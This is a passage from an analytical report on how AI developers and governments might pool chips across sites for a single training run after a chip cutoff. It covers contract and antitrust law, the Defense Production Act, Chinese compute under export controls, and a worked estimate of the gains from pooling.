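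Contracts protect cloud customers' access to chips for a while and slow down an owner who wants to pool those chips. To use every chip at the two Colossus sites for one training run, SpaceX would have to end its agreements with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI or persuade them to leave early. It would give up about $4.2 billion a month in customer payments, based on full delivery of the contracted capacity. Its cloud contracts usually allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice. A cloud company that has promised capacity for five years without such a clause would have to buy its customers out or risk being sued.

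### Mergers and joint training by rivals

A merger brings whole fleets under one management. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI did not pool two large AI fleets, because xAI already owned nearly all the relevant chips. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 18 percent of the running stock. But other companies owned almost all of those chips, and commercial leases often let the landlord object when a tenant's ownership changes. The chips would also have been a mix of Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, spread across sites in the United States.

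The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large mergers in advance and usually wait at least 30 days before closing. An in-depth investigation can last a year, and a merger between two of the few frontier developers would be an obvious target for one. The companies must keep operating as separate businesses until the deal closes, so signing a merger agreement wouldn't let them start pooling chips.

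Rivals could instead form a joint venture to train a single model. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally judge real research ventures by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A venture that trained a model no member could afford alone would have a reasonable defense. That defense would be much weaker if the members also agreed not to train competing models, or used their meetings to discuss prices. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for ventures that notify the government, but doesn't make them immune.

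The members would also have to decide who gets the finished model. A chip rental avoids that question, which is one reason it is much easier to arrange.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely basis for a US government order. Its main powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them. Section 101 gives the president two separate powers.

The first power lets the government put its orders ahead of others. An agency could buy a training run from a cloud company as a "rated" order, which the company would have to fill before its ordinary commercial work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order. It may refuse if, for the past two years, it has provided the service only for its own use. This power is therefore better suited to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle,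 which already sell AI compute, than to Meta, which could probably refuse for much of its fleet.

The second power is to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. The rules allow the government to make a company reserve capacity, limit how much of a resource anyone may use for a given purpose, or direct a company to take or stop a particular action. Allocation comes closer to what a large pool would need, but the government has rarely used it since the Cold War. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country. Those goods were still on their way to buyers, whereas a pool would need accelerators that companies have already installed and are using.

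Cloud computing might count as a service under the act, and a data center might count as a facility. No court appears to have decided whether those terms let the government take a cluster from one lab and assign it to another. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't be met otherwise without serious disruption. A chip cutoff would make those findings easier to justify.

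The act doesn't clearly permit the government to take ownership. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A company ordered to hand over its chips would probably sue on these grounds and ask a judge to suspend the order in the meantime.

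The act is more useful for companies willing to cooperate. Section 707 protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break a contract, which would remove much of a landlord's legal risk in displacing tenants. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they join a government-approved voluntary agreement. The government could therefore help rivals pool their chips long before it forced them to.

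### Consolidation in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, includes two hypothetical consolidations, one American and one Chinese.

In one of the two endings of the scenario AI 2027, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing AI companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, a fictional lab called OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

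The 20 percent starting point is plausible for late 2027. OpenAI used about 11 percent at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent and grow a third faster each year than the world total. This would give them about 36 percent by the end of 2027, or 18 percent each if they were the same size. Reaching 50 percent is harder. The five leading labs used a combined 38 percent at the end of 2025, so even merging all their compute would not have been enough then, although their share has probably risen since.

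The scenario's larger problem is that the trailing labs might not own most of the compute they use, so they could not sell it. To transfer the chips Anthropic uses, for example, the government would have to bind Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, relying on the least tested part of the act. OpenBrain also uses much of its compute to run many copies of AI researchers, which can work at separate sites. Controlling half the world's chips would not necessarily let one company use them all in one training run.

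In the scenario, the Chinese government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in mid-2026 and brings leading researchers into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The collective uses nearly half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. China has 12 percent of the world's AI compute in the scenario, so the collective would have about 6 percent. That share of the stock running in November 2026 is 2.3 million H100e, about one and a half times Colossus 2. But the zone grows mainly by receiving new chips. After a cutoff, the government would have to move in hardware from working data centers, which is much slower and takes compute away from whoever was using it.

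Some proposals would gather chips to prevent large training runs. A draft international agreement published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 would require countries to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared, monitored facilities. Two ordinary H100 servers reach that threshold, so the rule would cover nearly all serious AI hardware. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of what 100,000 H100s can do in a hundred days. Gathering chips this way would make them easier to inspect, but if a government later left the agreement, many of them would already be in large sites.

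## How Chinese developers have pooled chips under export controls

Chinese developers have faced a partial supply cutoff since October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. They have responded by buying weaker chips, renting better ones abroad and building very large systems from domestic chips. There is little sign that they have joined existing clusters for a single training run.

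### What still reached them

The 2022 US rules barred sales of Nvidia's A100 to China. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but have slower links between chips. The United States banned those a year later. Nvidia next sold China the H20, until April 2025. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's calculation speed but high memory bandwidth.

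ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much compute Chinese companies had obtained by each route as of early 2026:

| Route | Compute (H100e) | 90% range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H20, H800, A100 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | H100, H200, B200 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C |
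| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Recent Nvidia chips |

The total is about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. More than a third of it was outside China.

Even the domestic chips depended on foreign parts. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million chip dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more of that memory. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate 1.5 million, so memory limited production less than it had seemed to. Together, those chips provide only about 4% of the compute that Nvidia will produce in 2026.

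In January 2026, the United States began to consider licenses for the H200, but Beijing then held back imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each approved company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies each received about 10,000, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Those stored chips represent more compute than all the permitted purchases ChinaTalk counted. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China.

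In the same week, the US government moved to restrict Chinese developers' rental of chips abroad. A new rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The rule also requires new licenses for advanced chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If the rule works, Chinese developers could lose access to part of their largest source of compute, even though the chips would keep running.

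### Where the chips are

China's official total for AI computing was 2,185 exaFLOPS (1 exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2026, measured in a 16-bit format, according to Xinhua's *全国一体化算力监测落地* (2026). This is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. The March total of 1,882 exaFLOPS is equivalent to 1.9 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country. If growth continued at the March-to-June pace, the total would have reached about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in late November, or 7 percent of the 38 million running worldwide.

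More than 500 AI computing centers share this stock, so the average center had about 4,400 H100e in June. Epoch AI's estimates for five of the larger sites are:

| Site | Chip owner | Chips | Compute (H100e) | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | Huawei | H20, Ascend 910B, 910C and 950PR | 53,000 | 197 MW |
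| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | – | – | 48,000 | 118 MW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Alibaba | H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW |

The best-studied site is Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to look for signs of AI hardware there. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers. In the other two zones, they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Moving fans and water vapor suggested that three of the buildings were running.

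Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that the three buildings are about 76 percent full, the reported rate for the district, and so use 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building holds from what Huawei was selling four months before it opened. They estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

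The central estimate for Horinger, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, was 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 when the estimate was published and is 5.5 percent of the latest figure for that site. Horinger could still support a substantial training run without any pooling. In a 16-bit format at 30 percent utilization, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, five times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

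Alibaba's Zhangbei site is the largest in the table that uses only Nvidia chips. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data lists 213,211 H20s there, about half the number of chips at Abilene, with 3 percent of Abilene's compute. Training on all of them together would require a network with more than 200,000 endpoints to get the speed of 32,000 H100s. The H20's fast memory makes it much better suited to serving users than to training, and most of these chips are probably used for that.

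Little is publicly known about Chinese sites. The five in the table hold only about 12 percent of the projected national stock, and larger ones may be missing. The estimates also change a lot. In the first week of November, Epoch AI cut its figure for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising its view of which chips the site held. In June, it counted Zhangbei among sites with roughly 100,000 H100e or more, but in July its *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) put the site at a third of that.

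### A national market for spare capacity

Local governments backed many of China's data centers, and by 2025 there was a glut of computing capacity. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), Beijing wanted a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus, and the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies to connect the centers.

Much of that network now exists. Xinhua reports more than 70 data routes between computing hubs and other important regions, and 17 regional exchange nodes. In June, the monitoring system covered about 72 percent of the country's AI computing capacity, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. By September it had connected the platforms of all 31 mainland provinces. Economic Daily's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026) describes an online "computing supermarket" on the platform with more than 200 providers, 2,000 products and 10,000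 registered business customers.

These are achievements in selling computing capacity. A customer finds a free cluster, sends it a job and gets the result, and the job can run in a single center. To use several centers for one training run, the operator would have to free them all at once, give each a suitable share of the work and exchange gradients among them for weeks. The official announcements give numbers of customers and products but describe no training run across several centers.

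### How much capacity is idle

Chinese commentators often say that 60 to 70 percent of the country's AI computing is idle. The two figures behind this measure different things.

A Tencent Cloud manager put average GPU utilization at under 30 percent, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). He multiplied two factors. On average, GPUs run at 60 percent of their potential speed, and they are only half loaded. Filling all the idle time would therefore at most double the useful work. The rest of the loss comes from software and operation, and pooling would probably increase that loss.

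The other figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports the academy's finding that AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. But 434,000 chips available all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, and ChinaTalk estimates that about 4.4 million chips are inside China, not counting smuggled ones. Unless the academy uses an unusual unit, its figure covers roughly a tenth of the country's chips, perhaps mainly those for rent.

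The unused 2.4 billion hours would equal about 274,000 chips idle all year. Even if each chip were as fast as an H100, they would make up about a tenth of the national stock, well below two thirds.

Most of the idle chips are probably much slower than an H100. 郭 (2026) writes in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while those with lesser-known brands mostly sit idle. By ChinaTalk's count, the nine smaller Chinese brands had sold about 1.2 million chips, totaling 204,000 H100e, or 0.17 H100e per chip. If all the idle chips were of this kind, they would total less than 50,000 H100e.

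This also explains how Alibaba could have almost no idle cards, according to its chief executive, while local centers stood empty. Developers avoid the lesser chip brands because adapting a model to them takes time and may fail. Many centers offer only bare hardware, but customers want a working service. Local officials often planned these centers to meet targets for investment and size. Some are also too far from users. 郭 gives a delay of up to 100 milliseconds to Shanghai, compared with a target of 5 milliseconds for the most demanding services.

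For training, that delay would matter much less. A gradient exchange that took 0.1 seconds longer would lengthen a six-second step by under 2 percent. The small size of the centers is a bigger obstacle. A center with 1,000 of the lesser-known chips has about 170 H100e, so matching 100,000 H100s would take nearly 600 such centers, more than all the AI centers in China.

### Training across sites and chip types

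The only Chinese claim of efficient long-distance operation is for the Future Network Test Facility, a research network that opened in December 2025. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center company Introl, says the network spans about 2,000 kilometers, connects 40 cities and reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center.

The Chinese figure would be slightly better than Nvidia's 96 percent between Chicago and Ashburn, but unlike Nvidia's result, it comes without a model size or chip count. The percentage means little without them. If sites take 1.6 seconds to exchange the gradients of a small model and each step lasts 80 seconds, they lose only 2 percent, even on a modest link. The claim is consistent with the physical limits on long-distance training, but it doesn't show that a Chinese developer has trained a large model this way.

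Pooling different types of chips is better documented, mainly through tests of the H2 system on up to 2,432 chips. Getting them to work together efficiently is still a largely unsolved problem in China's national computing network. 郭 counts 578 computing pools connected to the network and says that efficiency falls sharply when they combine different chips. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* identifies the split between Nvidia's CUDA software and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as a main hurdle. Wuhu may have four chip types from two vendors on one campus, but there is no public evidence that Huawei trains a model on all of them together.

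Chips rented abroad would be a more attractive addition to a domestic run, because many are recent Nvidia models. According to ChinaTalk, network delays rule this out for large-scale training. That is doubtful, because training worked well in Nvidia's test despite a 21-millisecond delay. Bandwidth and the legal risk of depending on foreign sites are more serious obstacles. A developer can also avoid linking domestic and foreign chips by doing the whole run abroad.

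### Huawei's large systems

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them with very fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one scale-up network across 16 racks. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the system provides about 290 H100e, compared with 180 for Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's to provide 1.6 times the compute.

Optical links are a large part of a CloudMatrix's cost. An NVL72 fits in one rack and connects its chips with copper cables, but a CloudMatrix spans 16 racks, which is too far for copper. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that each CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100e would need about 2.4 million transceivers, while the same compute in GB200s would need about 240,000 for a full three-tier network. China can afford this approach partly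 because its companies make most of the world's optical transceivers.

Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts of electricity per H100e, 2.6 times as much as Abilene. This is less of a problem in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap, than it would be at most American sites. According to 赛格大道, Ulanqab alone has 12.5 gigawatts of data center capacity running or planned.

One of Huawei's newer designs, the planned SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips. Somala and Bye explain that giving thousands of chips full bandwidth to one another would be too expensive, so nearby chips get faster links than distant ones. Software then has to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, much as in a pool of separate clusters. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports on a larger system, with 15,488 chips and optical networking.

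Huawei also plans to combine 64 SuperPoDs into one larger system of some 524,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its training speed as 524 exaFLOPS in an 8-bit format, which equals about 265,000 H100e, or 18 percent of Colossus 2's total. If the chips failed as often as the GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run, about ten failures an hour would interrupt training, compared with about two for Blackwell chips with the same total speed.

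Huawei has shown that weak chips can form a powerful system, though with drawbacks. The method needs identical new hardware and a network designed together with it, so it would be of little help to a developer with a dozen old clusters in different cities.

### What the leading models were trained on

As far as public evidence goes, leading Chinese developers have trained on uniform clusters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Meituan, a delivery and services company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators in one cluster. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats that claim as an open technical question.

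Just changing chips can delay a model. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei hardware delayed its next model. The company has since chosen more Huawei chips, but again of one kind and in one place. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Somala and Bye equate each chip of this generation to roughly half an H100, so the cluster would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now.

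Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, mainly because the software is more reliable. Some developers may have combined sites or chip types without disclosing it, since export controls give them good reasons to keep their hardware secret. But secrecy would not explain why they keep building large uniform clusters.

Chinese developers' choices are better evidence of what they prefer than of what is feasible. They received new chips every year, so they could usually wait for the next uniform cluster or rent one abroad. Their models were also small enough to train at a single site. A complete cutoff would end the supply of new clusters and new rental capacity, which would make joining old clusters easier to justify. A developer in that position would have little Chinese experience to copy, and would probably do best to pool the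 few large sites with good chips first and use the hundreds of small sites for inference.

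## A worked estimate of the largest run that pooling could support

A national program that pooled several owners' chips could probably train with about twice the compute of a run on all of Colossus 2, the largest single site. A lab that linked three of its own large sites would roughly match the Colossus 2 run, and Google would fall somewhat short of it even if it pooled its scattered fleet. If the largest run before the cutoff used only a third of Colossus 2, these pooled runs would use two to six times as much compute as that run. Even a sixfold increase equals only about 13 months of recent growth in training compute.

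### The formula

The estimate multiplies four terms and divides by a fifth:

gain = (pool size × share released × share powered and connected × efficiency) ÷ size of the largest earlier run

| Term | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size | All the chips the developer or program could draw on, in H100e, including those in the earlier run | Estimated from chip sales, satellite images and permits |
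| Share released | The part of the pool that stops other work and joins the run | Judgment |
| Share powered and connected | The part of the released chips that has power and a fast enough link | Partly estimated, mostly judgment |
| Efficiency | Training progress per H100e, relative to one uniform cluster | Measured in small tests, judgment at frontier scale |
| Largest earlier run | The H100e that worked on the largest run before the cutoff | Site size estimated, share in use unknown |

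Efficiency covers both slower computing and poorer learning, such as when sites synchronize only occasionally. Both runs last a hundred days at a base utilization of 30 percent, so length and utilization cancel out.

The first term is the most reliable. Epoch AI expects its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 percent of the time for record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. No company has published the share of its chips it would release for one run.

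In a similar calculation for its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI guessed that the best-equipped company would have 33 percent of US AI capacity and devote 80 percent of that to training, so one run could use 26 percent of the national total. Both inputs look too high for a cutoff in late 2026. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and its AI lab uses less than half of that.

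### The run to beat

With its 1.475 million H100e, Colossus 2 could perform 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days.

The largest run before the cutoff may have used much less compute than Colossus 2 can supply. The largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is what 100,000 H100e can do in a hundred days. If the largest runs have since grown fivefold a year, the latest would be around 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 60 percent of what Colossus 2 can do. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so nobody outside the labs knows whether that growth continued. The second baseline used here is a third of what Colossus 2 can do, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is between these two figures.

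### Inputs for three cases

Each cell gives a central value, with the low and high values in parentheses.

| Case | Pool (million H100e) | Released | Powered and connected | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab linking two or three sites | 2.2 (1.8–2.7) | 75% (50–90%) | 90% (80–100%) | 95% (85–97%) |
| Hyperscaler pooling its fleet | 8 (7–9.5) | 25% (15–40%) | 70% (50–90%) | 80% (65–90%) |
| National program | 27 (21–34) | 30% (15–50%) | 50% (30–80%) | 70% (50–85%) |

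The case of a lab with similar sites is modeled on OpenAI, which uses Abilene and shares Microsoft's two Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin. Abilene and Atlanta together have 1.8 million H100e. Wisconsin adds about 450,000, and Epoch AI projected that it would reach 890,000 in February 2027. All three sites have recent Nvidia chips, and Microsoft has already connected the two Fairwater sites with dedicated fiber.

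The lab can release most of the chips at these sites because it can serve users from other sites. If OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, it will reach 7 million H100e by the end of the year. Three quarters of the chips at the three sites would be about 24 percent of that total. The efficiency figure is close to Nvidia's result for training between Chicago and Ashburn.

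**One hyperscaler.** Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Google's TPU shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double those in the second. If first-quarter shipments matched the second quarter's and installation takes three months, Google had about 8 million H100e running in late November.

Google DeepMind used about 40 percent of Google's running chips at the end of 2025. If it halved its experiments and took a quarter of its inference chips for a training run, as in the earlier example of a lab with 2 million H100e, the run would have 17 percent of Google's fleet. The central value of 25 percent assumes that Google also takes some chips from recommender systems and its cloud business.

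Google's chips are hard to gather because they are spread across many sites. Epoch AI's June data, including projections, show 2.2 million H100e at 15 Google sites by late November, with only 310,000 at the largest. Google's other chips are at sites missing from that data. The estimate assumes 80 percent efficiency because mixed Nvidia clusters averaged 83 percent of the speed of uniform ones in the tests.

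**A national program.** If the five hyperscalers still own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, they have 27 million of the 38 million H100e running in November 2026. The low figure assumes that chips take two quarters to enter service, and the high one counts every chip sold. Some of the hyperscalers' chips are abroad. The United States had about 75 percent of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. That share would put 28 million H100e in the country, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total.

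The 30 largest sites hold about 28 percent of the world's running compute. A program could connect a larger share of the chips it released by moving inference to smaller sites and training at the large ones, so this estimate uses a central value of 50 percent for that share. The run would combine GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, probably by training separate copies of the model that synchronize only occasionally. In Google's tests, dividing the training among eight copies wasted about a fifth of the compute. Allowing for a further loss of a tenth from differences in hardware brings efficiency to about 70 percent.

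### Results

The effective size of each run is the number of H100e in one uniform cluster that would do the same work. The low end of each range combines all the low values, and the high end combines all the high ones.

| Case | Effective size (million H100e) | FLOP in 100 days | Gain over all of Colossus 2 | Gain over a third of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 1.4 (0.6–2.4) | 7 × 10²⁷ (3–12 × 10²⁷) | 1.0 (0.4–1.6) | 2.9 (1.2–4.8) |
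| Hyperscaler | 1.1 (0.3–3.1) | 6 × 10²⁷ (2–16 × 10²⁷) | 0.8 (0.2–2.1) | 2.3 (0.7–6.3) |
| National program | 2.8 (0.5–11.6) | 15 × 10²⁷ (2–59 × 10²⁷) | 1.9 (0.3–7.8) | 5.8 (1.0–24) |

A gain below 1 means the pooled run would be smaller than the run it is compared with. The four terms are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If their errors are independent, the likely gain over all of Colossus 2 is 0.6 to 1.3 for the lab, 0.4 to 1.3 for the hyperscaler and 0.7 to 4 for the national program.

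Most developers could never have used all of Colossus 2, so pooling would gain them more relative to their own largest site. OpenAI's pooled run would be 1.4 times the size of a run on all of Abilene. Google's would be 3.6 times the size of a run at its largest listed site, in Pryor, Oklahoma.

A simpler national program could use only the five largest sites, which together have 4.85 million H100e. If it took every chip there and reached 70 percent efficiency, the gain over all of Colossus 2 would be a factor of 2.3. That is slightly more than the central estimate for the national program, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would lose their largest sites for the length of the run.

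Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that consolidating US compute alone would make the largest run four to five times bigger. They assumed that a merged project would put the same share of its chips into one run as the largest developer does now, so their figure is comparable to the 5.8-fold gain over a run on part of a site, not the 1.9-fold gain over a run on a full site.

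Berg and Ho also considered a much larger project with 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, most of them new. They calculated that it could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a hundred days. At 30 percent utilization, the same chips would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They expected the project to need 7.4 gigawatts at one location, but at the efficiency of today's Blackwell sites, the computing hardware alone would need about 22 gigawatts. A program on that scale would have to link chips at many sites.

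Other limits on training are unlikely to stop these runs. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that delays within and between chips would not cap a run below 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is at least 50 times the highest figure in the table. It also expected that by 2030 there would be enough training data for a run of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly above the table's highest figure.

### Which term matters most

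Changing one term at a time in the national case, while the others stay at their central values, gives these gains:

| Term | Values tried | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest earlier run | All of Colossus 2, a third of it, or a run the size of Grok 4's | 1.9, 5.8 or 29 |
| Share released | 15% to 50% | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Share powered and connected | 30% to 80% | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Efficiency | 50% to 85% | 1.4 to 2.3 |
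| Pool size | 21 to 34 million H100e | 1.5 to 2.4 |

The baseline matters most because it varies by a factor of 15, and it reflects the size of past runs more than the effect of pooling. A developer whose last run used few of its chips could do a much larger run even on a single site. Among the other four terms, the share released has the largest effect in all three cases.

Engineering improvements have a smaller effect. Raising the national program's efficiency from 70 to 100 percent would multiply the gain by 1.4, as would releasing 43 percent of the chips instead of 30 percent. For the lab with similar sites, efficiency is already so high that raising it to 100 percent would add only 5 percent to the gain.

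### Months of past growth

To convert a gain into time, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(gain)

At the record site's seven-month doubling time, a fourfold gain is two doublings, or 14 months of growth. Training compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts its growth at fivefold a year since 2020, or one doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fourfold gain is about 10 months of growth.

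| Gain | Example | Growth in the record site | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | National program, all of Colossus 2 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2.3 | Hyperscaler, a third of Colossus 2 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 2.9 | Lab, a third of Colossus 2 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 4 | – | 14 months | 10 months |
| 5.8 | National program, a third of Colossus 2 | 18 months | 13 months |

Training compute is the better measure because the gain is in the size of a run. Its growth rate is also less uncertain. The 90 percent interval is four- to sixfold a year, so a fourfold gain equals 9 to 12 months of growth. When Epoch AI varied its site data to allow for errors, the growth of the record site ranged from 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year, which would put the 14-month estimate anywhere from 10 to 20 months.

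Construction plans make pooling look somewhat better than these trends do. QTS Cedar Rapids is the first single site that would exceed the national program's 2.8 million effective H100e, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 3.5 million in November 2027. By that measure, the program could support a 2.8 million H100e run about a year before any single site could.

### Why the gain happens once

Pooling increases the share of existing chips that work on one run, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Before the cutoff, the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, so a developer could enlarge its runs while using the same fraction of the stock. After the cutoff, a program that has already moved 30 percent of its chips to training can move more, but each further shift takes chips from more valuable work than the last.

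The 38 million H100e running in November 2026 have 26 times the computing power of Colossus 2. If they all worked on a single run with no loss of efficiency, which is the upper limit, the gain would equal 24 months of growth in training compute at the past rate. A realistic pool would provide far fewer months of growth.

### Running longer instead

Training for longer on the same chips requires no new fiber or mixed hardware, but a longer run with a fixed end date must start earlier and so use older methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs lose value beyond 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

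A simple formula reproduces this estimate. Suppose that every year, better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful and better hardware lets each dollar buy 1.35 times as much compute. The value of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to L ÷ (3 × 1.35)ᴸ, which is highest at 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. After a cutoff, hardware stops improving, so the factor of 1.35 no longer applies and the best length rises to 1 ÷ ln(3) = 0.91 years, or about 11 months.

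| Length of run | Compute relative to 100 days | Value relative to 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 months | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 18 months | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 7.3 | 1.1 |

An 18-month run would therefore produce a model no better than a six-month run that finished on the same day, while occupying the chips three times as long. The formula somewhat overstates the loss, because developers can adopt some improvements during a run. The best length depends on how fast algorithms improve. Across Epoch AI's range, it falls from 17 months if they improve twofold a year to 7 months if they improve sixfold.

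Pooling compares well with a longer run that uses the same total chip time. Tripling the length of a hundred-day run multiplies its value by about 1.6. Tripling the number of chips adds more value if the pool's efficiency is above 55 percent, as it is in the central estimates for all three cases. A developer could pool chips and also extend the run, but the length of frontier runs has already been growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach the point of diminishing value around 2027.

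### Better algorithms instead

Better algorithms can bring a new gain every year, unlike pooling or longer runs. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would match a fourfold gain from pooling in about 15 months. After three years, they would make each chip 27 times as effective, slightly more than the gain from putting every running AI chip in the world on one run. At twofold a year, the gain after three years would be eightfold.

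Algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which also need chips. Halving the chips available for experiments during a single hundred-day run would probably slow progress only slightly, but a developer that kept its chips pooled all year would risk a larger slowdown. If algorithms improved twofold over the year instead of threefold, each chip would end the year a third less useful than it would otherwise have been, which would cancel a 1.5-fold gain from pooling.
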